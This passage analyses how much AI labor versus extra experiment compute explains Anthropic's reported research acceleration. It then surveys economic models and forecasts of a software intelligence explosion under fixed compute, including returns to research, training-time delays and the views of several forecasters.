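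A 10x labor speedup is also more useful than ten times as many researchers, who would duplicate one another's work and need coordinating. Cotra compares it to giving every researcher ten days for each day that passes outside. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* uses the same definition, in which AI's help is as useful as making employees faster at everything, including meetings and thinking, by the stated factor. Its author, Ryan Greenblatt, considered even a 4x speedup of this kind very unlikely at the time.

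### Staff reports and lines of code

Cotra notes that 10x is surprisingly close to what Anthropic's employees report. In informal Slack polls in October, employees voting by emoji reaction said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the result as very loose evidence.

People may well be reporting how fast they finish tasks, including some they wouldn't otherwise have bothered with. Participants in a METR (2026) survey said AI had made them a median of 3x faster but had raised the value of their work only 1.4x to 2x. In an earlier METR experiment, software developers even thought AI had sped them up by about 20 percent when it had slowed them down by about 20 percent. Those developers had much less experience with AI than Anthropic's staff have now, however. The agreement between 10x and 12x therefore adds little to Cotra's case.

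Kwa (2026), also at METR, instead tried to estimate the speedup from employees' output. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026, its contributors each merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps with nothing else. In a Cobb–Douglas function of coding and other work, eight times as much code then makes a researcher 8^0.5, or 2.8 times, as productive. The answer barely changes if coding and other work are harder or easier to substitute for each other:

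| Elasticity between coding and other work | Implied speedup in coding | Share of time now spent coding | Speedup of the researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |

When extra code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers spend the time they save on that other work. Producing eight times as much code then requires AI to make coding 23 times as fast. When code is a good substitute, researchers spend most of their day on it, and a 4.8-fold speedup is enough. The two effects nearly cancel out, but this is a coincidence that holds when output grows around seven- or eightfold. This elasticity applies to tasks within a researcher's day, so it can't be used to judge whether labor can replace experiment compute.

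The result is more sensitive to code quality. If AI mostly speeds up unimportant code, Kwa's estimate falls to between 2.3x and 2.7x. If AI also takes 1.83 times as many lines to do the same job, the real increase in code is 4.4x and the estimate falls to around 2x. Researchers may also be writing code that isn't very useful, because writing it has become easy or fun. Making all other work 1.3 times as fast would raise the simple estimate from 2.8x to 3.2x. Kwa settles on about 2.5x from coding agents alone, and says that others at METR disagree.

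That is far below Cotra's 10x, although the two estimates are for different times and different kinds of work. Cotra's figure is for the fall, and code per contributor rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times in early 2026 and 8 times in the spring. On Kwa's simplest formula, coding agents alone would have to increase code output 100-fold to make a researcher ten times as productive, so much of the 10x would have to come from AI helping researchers think, plan and interpret results. METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though researchers described "signs of life".

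Running Cotra's calculation forward from Kwa's estimate gives a much smaller acceleration. Greenblatt proposed that research progress depends on labor to the power 0.55 and compute to the power 0.45. A 2.5-fold speedup in labor then makes software progress about 1.7 times as fast. If software and training compute normally contribute equally, overall progress becomes about 1.3 times as fast. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of 1.15x to 1.3x this year. If METR's central estimate is right, either AI helped with far more than code or Anthropic's researchers also had more of some other resource.

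### Who bought the experiments?

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that much of the acceleration came from more compute for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in experiment compute. When AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas worth testing, so the company has a strong reason to give them more chips.

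Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's formula:

software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

Suppose AI multiplies effective labor by 2.5, and the company also multiplies experiment compute by 2.5 beyond its usual growth. The added labor speeds up software progress by a factor of 2.5^0.55, or 1.66, and the added compute by a factor of 2.5^0.45, or 1.51. Together they make progress 2.5 times as fast. On a logarithmic scale, labor accounts for 55 percent of the gain and compute for 45 percent, and this split holds for any equal proportional increase in both inputs.

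Tadepalli then divides METR's 80 percent in that proportion, attributing 44 percent of the acceleration (0.55 × 80) to AI labor and 36 percent to experiment compute. METR didn't attribute the other 20 percent to AI.

Anthropic hasn't published how much its experiment compute grew, so this argument relies on what a sensible company would have done. Its most questionable assumption is that each additional unit of compute costs the same as the last. According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, Tadepalli makes this assumption but concedes that it is probably false. At a constant price, a company that wants to keep labor and compute equally worth buying should scale them together. But Anthropic can get more experiment compute only by buying scarce chips or by taking them away from training and paying customers, so the price probably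 rises as it wants more.

AI labor would get more of the credit if each additional unit of experiment compute cost more than the last. Barlark reports that AI's share would reach 80 percent only if the cost of an additional unit rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling of experiment compute. In that case, Anthropic would have responded to a fivefold gain in labor, for example, with only about 1.6 times as much experiment compute. Anthropic could also have been slow to reallocate its chips, but Tadepalli would be "shocked" if a frontier company weren't constantly adjusting its allocation. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how steeply its costs rise, so the 44 percent figure is better read as the result of one plausible case than as a measurement.

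The 0.55 weight on labor could also be wrong, and spending data suggest it is too high. If compute has a weight of two-thirds, as Ho and Whitfill guess, and both inputs rise equally, AI labor's contribution to the 80 percent falls to about 27 percentage points.

Anthropic researchers' comments to METR fit Tadepalli's account well. Brinsa reports that one researcher said they used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but tried far more ideas with AI. Another, quoted by Barlark, was "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute". AI seems to have helped these researchers partly by letting them use more chips, whereas others save compute through better theories or better judgment about which experiments to skip.

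METR also saw no significant bottleneck in experiment compute over the next twelve months. Tadepalli accepts this but takes it to mean that Anthropic can keep adding chips. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, treats the lack of an obvious bottleneck as a reason to take the central finding seriously. Anthropic redacted the details, so they can't settle the matter. Partway through the assessment, the company also withdrew from a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety.

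METR's 80 percent and Tadepalli's 44 percent could both be right. Tadepalli suggests that METR may have credited AI with the extra experiments, since Anthropic would have had little use for the additional compute without AI to write the code. Crediting AI this way is reasonable when asking whether the speedup would have happened without AI, but it exaggerates how much would have happened without the additional chips.

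### OpenAI and Google over the same period

AI labor may have contributed even less if Anthropic's speedup in late 2025 came from large-scale reasoning training, which reached OpenAI a year earlier. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running collection of posts begun in 2024, points out that OpenAI's scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index also began rising about twice as fast, but in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models and coding agents were still too weak to have helped much. Anthropic's scores showed no such change in 2024 but a very similar one in late 2025.

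METR partly agrees with this, since it thinks other factors mattered in late 2025. Its 80 percent figure refers to what is keeping progress fast now, and a steady trend can't show whether its cause has changed. Training methods could have started the acceleration, and AI labor could have sustained it as the easy gains from reasoning ran out. METR had evidence for attributing the current pace mostly to AI, but its reasons are redacted.

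OpenAI is a useful comparison because, by its own count, its agents do about three times as much work as its people. If that much AI labor were enough to double the pace of progress, OpenAI's trend should have steepened a second time. In the public scores, nostalgebraist sees only one doubling at each company. But these scores are sparse and leave out unreleased models, which noticeably changed METR's estimate for Anthropic. OpenAI's own account also doesn't separate the effects of agents and chips, so it can't be used to answer the question.

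Google's models have stayed close as well. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 on Epoch's index in October, level with Claude Fable 5.1 and just behind the joint leaders, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. That was the closest Google had come to the frontier since February. So whatever Anthropic gained from AI labor hadn't given its released models a clear lead. All three companies may have gained about equally, or the others may have made up the difference with more compute. Scores from a single date aren't enough to tell which.

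### What would have happened with fewer chips

None of the three companies held compute fixed, but Greenblatt's formula can show how much the missing figure for experiment compute matters. The table starts from the assumption that software progress at Anthropic is 2.5 times as fast as before, and gives how fast it would be with the same labor but no extra experiment compute.

| Extra experiment compute, beyond its usual growth | Labor speedup this implies | Pace without the extra compute |
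|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3x | 2.5x |
| 1.5x | 3.8x | 2.1x |
| 2.5x | 2.5x | 1.7x |

All three rows fit the published evidence. Even in the last row, AI labor alone makes software progress substantially faster, so Tadepalli's objection lowers the estimated effect of AI labor but doesn't make it trivial. Tadepalli concludes from the objection that limits on research compute would slow AI progress more than METR's 80 percent suggests.

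But experiment compute keeps growing at its usual rate in every row. Kwa puts current growth in compute at threefold a year, which by the same formula makes research about 1.6 times as productive each year. If that growth stopped, labor would have to grow an additional 2.5-fold a year to make up for it. AI might provide this for a while. On Kwa's simplest formula, the speedup from coding agents rose from 1.6x in late 2025 to 2.8x two quarters later, slightly faster than necessary. But part of that rise may come from verbose or unimportant code, and the formula assumes additional labor never stops helping. Because compute grew quickly throughout, Anthropic's researchers had little chance to reach a limit on how much additional labor helps, if there is one.

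## How fast automated research could go with fixed compute

Many forecasts of automated research assume that AI systems do all the work of AI researchers and that the supply of chips stops growing. No company has been in that position, so forecasters use a growth formula from economics and estimate its parameters from past progress. The most important parameter is the returns to research, *r*, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once.

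### When progress accelerates

In a 2025 essay for Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson explain *r* with a toy model. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double software efficiency, so the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress slows even though the workforce keeps growing.

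Now suppose the second doubling takes only three papers, and so a month and a half. If the number of papers needed per doubling keeps growing at that rate, each later doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before. All the doublings together, however many there are, fit into eight months. In reality, some physical limit would slow progress before then.

More generally, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the last, while the workforce has doubled. So each doubling takes this many times as long as the one before:

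2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

The result is below 1, and progress accelerates, whenever *r* is above 1.

This assumes that AI labor grows in step with software efficiency and that nothing else limits research. Greenblatt's formula, which gives labor an exponent of 0.55 and experiment compute an exponent of 0.45, is less optimistic. With experiment compute fixed, twice as many researchers get only 2^0.55, or about 1.46, times as much done. Each doubling of software efficiency then takes 2^(1/*r* − 0.55) times as long as the last, so progress accelerates only if *r* is above 1/0.55, or about 1.8.

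The table shows both versions for the first year after full automation, assuming the first doubling takes one month. That is the fast end of Eth and Davidson's rough guess of a month or two.

| *r* | First-year gain, labor the only limit | First-year gain, experiment compute fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13x | 8x |
| 0.7 | 46x | 15x |
| 1 | 4,096x | 42x |
| 1.5 | unlimited after 4.8 months | 400x |
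| 2 | unlimited after 3.4 months | 37,000x |

Progress can be fast without accelerating. With *r* at 1 and experiment compute fixed, each doubling takes longer than the last, but efficiency still rises 42-fold in a year, compared with perhaps 3- to 10-fold a year recently. The result also depends heavily on the starting speed, and would fall to 13-fold if the first doubling took two months.

The threshold of 1.8 leaves out improvements in the quality of the researchers. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that models of this type describe an explosion in the amount of labor, not in intelligence. If each doubling of efficiency also made the researchers smarter, so that it was worth quadrupling their number instead of doubling it, the threshold would fall from 1.8 to 0.9. Nobody has measured how many average researchers a smarter one is worth.

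The threshold would also fall if better software let the same chips run more useful experiments. But Greenblatt's formula has no limit on how much extra labor can help. If there is a limit in practice, progress could stall even with a high *r*.

### Estimates of r from past progress

Researchers usually estimate *r* by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Eth and Davidson relied mainly on estimates by Epoch AI, which measured effort by the number of researchers in a field. Ho and Whitfill later made their own estimates using the number of published papers. Tadepalli lists their estimates alongside others.

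| Field | *r* | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.9 | 1.1 to 3.2 |
| Computer vision (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.3 | 0.7 to 2.1 |
| Computer vision (Eth and Davidson) | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, data needed (Eth and Davidson) | 1.6 | – |
| Chess programs (Eth and Davidson) | 0.8 | – |
| SAT solvers (Eth and Davidson) | 3.5 | – |

Most of these estimates are above 1, but only those for language models and SAT solvers exceed 1.8. Eth and Davidson had no published estimate for language models, but a preliminary analysis by Epoch AI suggested that *r* was at least as high there as in vision.

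They then adjusted the figures by judgment. Techniques that developers add after the main training run might double *r*, because they multiply the gains from better training. Entirely new abilities, which efficiency measures don't capture, might double it again. This gave them a range of roughly 1 to 4. They lowered it to between 0.5 and 2 for a world with fixed hardware, because growing compute may have driven much of the past progress. Progress would slow rapidly at the low end of that range and accelerate explosively at the high end.

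Ho and Whitfill argued in November 2025 that the data are too weak to decide the question. Counts of language papers miss ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, which the transformer took from computer vision. Measures of progress give only an average growth rate over many years. The formula comes from studies of whole economies, where research inputs grow by a few percent a year, but forecasters apply it to a workforce that grows a thousandfold. Because it doesn't limit how much work researchers can do in parallel, it predicts almost any amount of progress in five minutes if there are enough researchers.

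Ho and Whitfill also made an estimate based on OpenAI's inputs, with compute spending growing about 3.7x a year, staff 2.3x and efficiency 3x. The table shows the calculation repeated with two weights on labor, Greenblatt's 0.55 and Ho and Whitfill's one-third, and with efficiency growing 10x a year, the rate Ho now considers most likely.

| Efficiency growth per year | Weight on labor | *r* | *r* needed for acceleration with fixed compute |
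|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 0.55 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| 3x | 1/3 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| 10x | 0.55 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| 10x | 1/3 | 2.0 | 3.0 |

The model predicts acceleration only in the third row, so whether it produces an explosion depends on two numbers that nobody outside the companies knows well.

### The experiments Ho and Whitfill proposed

Ho and Whitfill concluded that researchers would now learn more from experiments than from further statistical analysis of old data. They suggested several experiments, including one to measure how much software progress comes from better training data. Patel and Han have since measured this with small models and found that data mattered more than model design.

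Another proposal was a randomized trial of compute budgets, which Cunningham and colleagues still listed as missing data in September 2026. The closest public substitute is Prime Intellect's test on the NanoGPT speedrun, in which better models made far more progress on the same eight chips, even after the same number of experiments. This result supports the idea that smarter researchers need less compute, at least when a full training run takes minutes.

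Ho and Whitfill also suggested testing how well methods that work in small training runs carry over to large ones, a test that only a few companies can afford at frontier scale.

### Correcting r for growing training compute

The savings from scale-dependent improvements grow as companies buy more chips. With fixed compute, only the initial savings remain, so estimates of *r* need to come down.

*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains its best model of 2025 with 10²⁵ FLOP and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10²⁵. Matching the 2026 model with 2025 methods would take 10²⁶ FLOP, so the company calculates an efficiency gain of 3.3x. To measure the gain at constant compute, it should also use the 2026 methods to train a model with only 10²⁵ FLOP. If the 2025 methods need 2.5 × 10²⁵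 FLOP to match that smaller model, the gain is 2.5x.

Because *r* is a ratio of growth rates, the correction must use the logarithms of 2.5 and 3.3. The first is about three quarters of the second, so *r* falls by about a quarter. An estimate of 1.9 would become 1.4, and an estimate of 1.3 would become 1.0.

Davidson thinks a correction of this size is too small to be a significant obstacle. He guesses that AI companies measure progress by comparing each model with methods from a few months or a year earlier, and training compute doesn't grow much in that time. Those methods already include the transformer, so its growing advantage over even older designs doesn't count as new progress.

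Davidson's argument therefore works better for the companies' private figures than for the published estimates of *r*, which come from trends over many years and could need a large correction. Forethought calculated from Gundlach and colleagues' results that efficiency doubled about every 7 months between 2017 and 2025 at the compute developers used, but only every 13 months at a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP. Using the slower rate cuts *r* nearly in half. Almost all the progress at constant compute came from the transformer, without which the doubling time would be far longer.

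In his essay for Epoch AI, Ho says that existing models could heavily overstate the importance of research effort for this reason. He also thinks software has improved faster than those models assume, which raises *r* several-fold, so he isn't sure of the net effect. Overall, he finds an explosion less likely than he did before looking into it. In September 2026, Davidson wrote for Forethought that progress might be half as fast if training compute stayed constant, and that this "could very plausibly block a software intelligence explosion". He published his more relaxed assessment in November.

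Companies could largely settle the disagreement by training a model with their newest methods at last year's scale and publishing both gains, as Davidson urges. But this comparison would not capture how growing compute also makes good ideas easier to find by allowing larger runs.

An intelligence explosion might also get started more easily if some methods work only at large scale. Forethought points out that researchers may not have explored the methods that become useful only at very large scale. If companies automate research after another big increase in training compute, the automated researchers could have many new ideas to find, even if the number of chips then stopped growing.

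### The time it takes to train a model

Pretraining a frontier model can take months. If every generation of AI researchers has to wait for a training run before it can build a better successor, progress can't keep accelerating the way the toy model predicts.

Eth and Davidson reply that companies can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, a company could cut the length of a run to a third and still have a tenfold gain left to improve the model. On a logarithmic scale, about a third of the gain would then go to speed. Companies can also improve a model without retraining it from scratch, for example with short fine-tuning runs or better software around the model. Eth and Davidson expect training time to delay an explosion but probably not prevent one.

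Many models of an intelligence explosion predict infinite capability by a certain date, which their users take as a sign that the model will stop applying before then. Ord proves that growth of this kind is impossible unless the time for one trip around the feedback loop shrinks toward zero, so a fixed delay would rule it out. Growth can still be faster than exponential while remaining finite on every date. Suppose a company needs three months for each generation, and the efficiency gains in one year are 2x, 4x, 8x and 16x. Efficiency rises 1,024-fold that year, and it would rise 67-million-fold the next if the pattern continued.

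Burtsev (2026) reaches a related limit in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, using an idea from epidemiology called the "reproduction number". Here it compares how strongly better AI speeds up research with how quickly further progress gets harder. If it is above 1, a small improvement leads to larger ones in later development cycles. The effect of a small improvement can be multiplied by at most the reproduction number in each cycle, however much research a company does each month. With a reproduction number of 1.5, the effect can grow by at most 2.25x a year if a cycle takes six months, but about 11x if it takes two months. Past a certain point, shortening the cycle helps more than adding researchers.

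### New methods that nobody has written about

Davidson's September essay describes another possible delay, which he calls a "paradigm tax". Today's models know a lot about transformers because people have written millions of posts, tutorials and programs about them. When AI researchers invent a replacement, there will be no such body of writing about it. Models need far more examples than people do to learn a new idea, so they could match human researchers on existing methods and then fall behind on their own inventions.

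AI could write the missing tutorials and code, but that would take work, and models often learn less well from synthetic text than from human text. Davidson expects this handicap to slow progress without stopping it from accelerating, because he thinks it is about the same for every new paradigm. If every step takes 50 percent longer, a step that would have been shorter than the last is still shorter.

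The conclusion depends on the handicap staying constant. If more advanced methods needed ever more examples, or if producing those examples took a growing share of the fixed compute, the handicap would grow at every step and lower *r*. Davidson has a good answer to the simplest worry about data, which is that the amount can't keep growing. Researchers can reuse the same data in every experiment, and part of software progress is learning more from less data.

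### Two economic models from 2026

In their paper on recursive self-improvement, Cunningham and colleagues suggest a way to check whether the feedback loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. They multiply three numbers:

- the returns to research, which they put at 1 because efficiency and research inputs have both been growing about 3x a year;
- the rise in research productivity for each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which they put at about 9 percent since coding agents appeared;
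- the number of points the index rises when efficiency grows by a factor of 2.7, which is about 6.5.

The product is 1 × 0.09 × 6.5, or about 0.59. Progress would accelerate without more compute or people only if the product exceeded 1, so the feedback loop is about 60 percent as strong as it would need to be. To reach that threshold, each point would have to raise research productivity by about 15 percent instead of 9. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been growing.

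The 9 percent figure is based on reported productivity gains among engineers, which are a poor guide to research output. The estimate of the returns to research is just as uncertain. If efficiency grows 10x a year, as Ho guesses, the returns rise to 2.1 and the product to 1.2, which would mean that self-sustaining acceleration has already begun.

Cunningham and colleagues also explain why an acceleration might not last. AI will probably improve some parts of training much faster than others. If the code that runs on the chips already reaches 50 percent of its theoretical maximum speed, AI can make it at most twice as fast. Progress could surge while AI makes such gains and then stall on the parts where it is less useful.

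Tadepalli's model separates two kinds of improvement. AI has to become more efficient, so that the same chips supply more labor, and it has to become able to do more AI research tasks. Otherwise the tasks left to humans limit the pace of research. An explosion requires the returns on both to exceed 1.

Tadepalli estimates returns of 1.07 for efficiency, barely above the threshold of 1, and 3.45 for capability. The capability estimate is based on METR's measurements of the longest tasks AI can complete. As a rough rule, each time that length doubles, AI automates about 60 percent of the research work that still requires people. Both returns exceed 1 in 49 percent of simulations that vary the inputs across their plausible ranges.

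Tadepalli stresses that the 49 percent figure isn't a forecast. The model leaves out limits on experiment and training compute, and adding them would probably lower the figure. The more useful result is that uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other inputs combined.

### What forecasters expect

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimated a 60 percent chance that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into one. Their answer depends on the initial speedup from automation, on *r*, and on how far software is from its physical limits. Forethought's podcast episode *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) discusses an estimate of the distance to those limits based on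 the Chinchilla formula, in which the ideal system resembles a brain the size of a honeybee's that learns for a million years. James Tillman, a researcher at Forethought, doubts that estimate.

Ho leans against an explosion because he expects compute to be a strong bottleneck, but he still gives about a 15 percent chance that software could become 100,000 times as efficient in a year. That falls within the 10 to 40 percent range Davidson has given for a similar gain on fixed hardware, although the two are often on opposite sides of this debate. In the first table above, even an *r* of 2 gives only a 37,000x gain when experiment compute is fixed.

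Dwarkesh Patel now forecasts faster AI progress, largely because of AI's advances in mathematics. Earlier in 2026, Patel thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

Mathematics shows what AI labor can do when experiments are almost unnecessary. A computer can check a formal proof without training a new model, so more thinking leads fairly directly to more results. AI research has some problems like this, such as making a calculation run faster on a given chip. But to find out whether a new method works in a large model, researchers usually have to train one. AI's record in mathematics is therefore good evidence that it will supply excellent research labor, but much weaker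 evidence about how far that labor could get without more chips.

Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In a debate that Patel published on November 27, 2026, Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. These estimates fit his earlier argument, made with Matthew Barnett, that automated research would soon run short of compute. Neither Patel nor Erdil assumes a fixed stock of chips, so both of their forecasts would presumably be later if the stock stopped growing now.
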